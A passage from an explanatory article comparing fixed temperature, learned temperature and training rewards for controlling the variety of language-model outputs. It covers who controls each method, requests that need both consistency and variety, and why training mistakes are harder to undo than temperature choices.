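| Fixed setting | How random every token is | The developer, or the provider if it locks the setting | Every request of the wrong kind gets an unsuitable level until someone changes the number |
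| Learned temperature | How random each response or token is | Whoever chooses the reward that scores the responses | One response gets an unsuitable level |
| Training reward | Which answers the model tends to give at any temperature | Whoever defines quality and difference | The model's habits change for every user, until someone retrains it |

The user does not set the target directly in any of these approaches. In Adaptive Decoding, the reward model's scores determined the level of variety, so nobody chose it. A training reward gives the developer the most control over content, because it can make a model suggest other stores or plots that sampling would rarely produce. It also requires the developer to make the most decisions about which differences count.

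Requests that need both consistency and variety are difficult for all three methods. The question about severe chronic pain that Dhingra discusses is one such request, so a single temperature for the whole response can't suit it. Setting a temperature for each token could keep a dose fixed, but trials of that method were disappointing even on simpler tasks. A reward based on one category per prompt has the same problem as a single temperature.

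Developers can also undo a mistaken temperature choice more easily than a mistake in training. Suppose a user asks for "the story of how Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin". A learned temperature system might classify this as creative writing and choose a temperature of 1. With most models, that would reduce accuracy only slightly, and the system would classify the next request separately. But if a training reward treated such requests as fiction, the model could learn to vary the events it describes.

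Lowering the temperature afterwards would fix only part of the problem. At a temperature of 0.1, the Llama model that Jain and colleagues trained with task-specific judges still gave, on average, 2.6 different answers out of five to questions with one right answer, compared with 1.1 for the original model.
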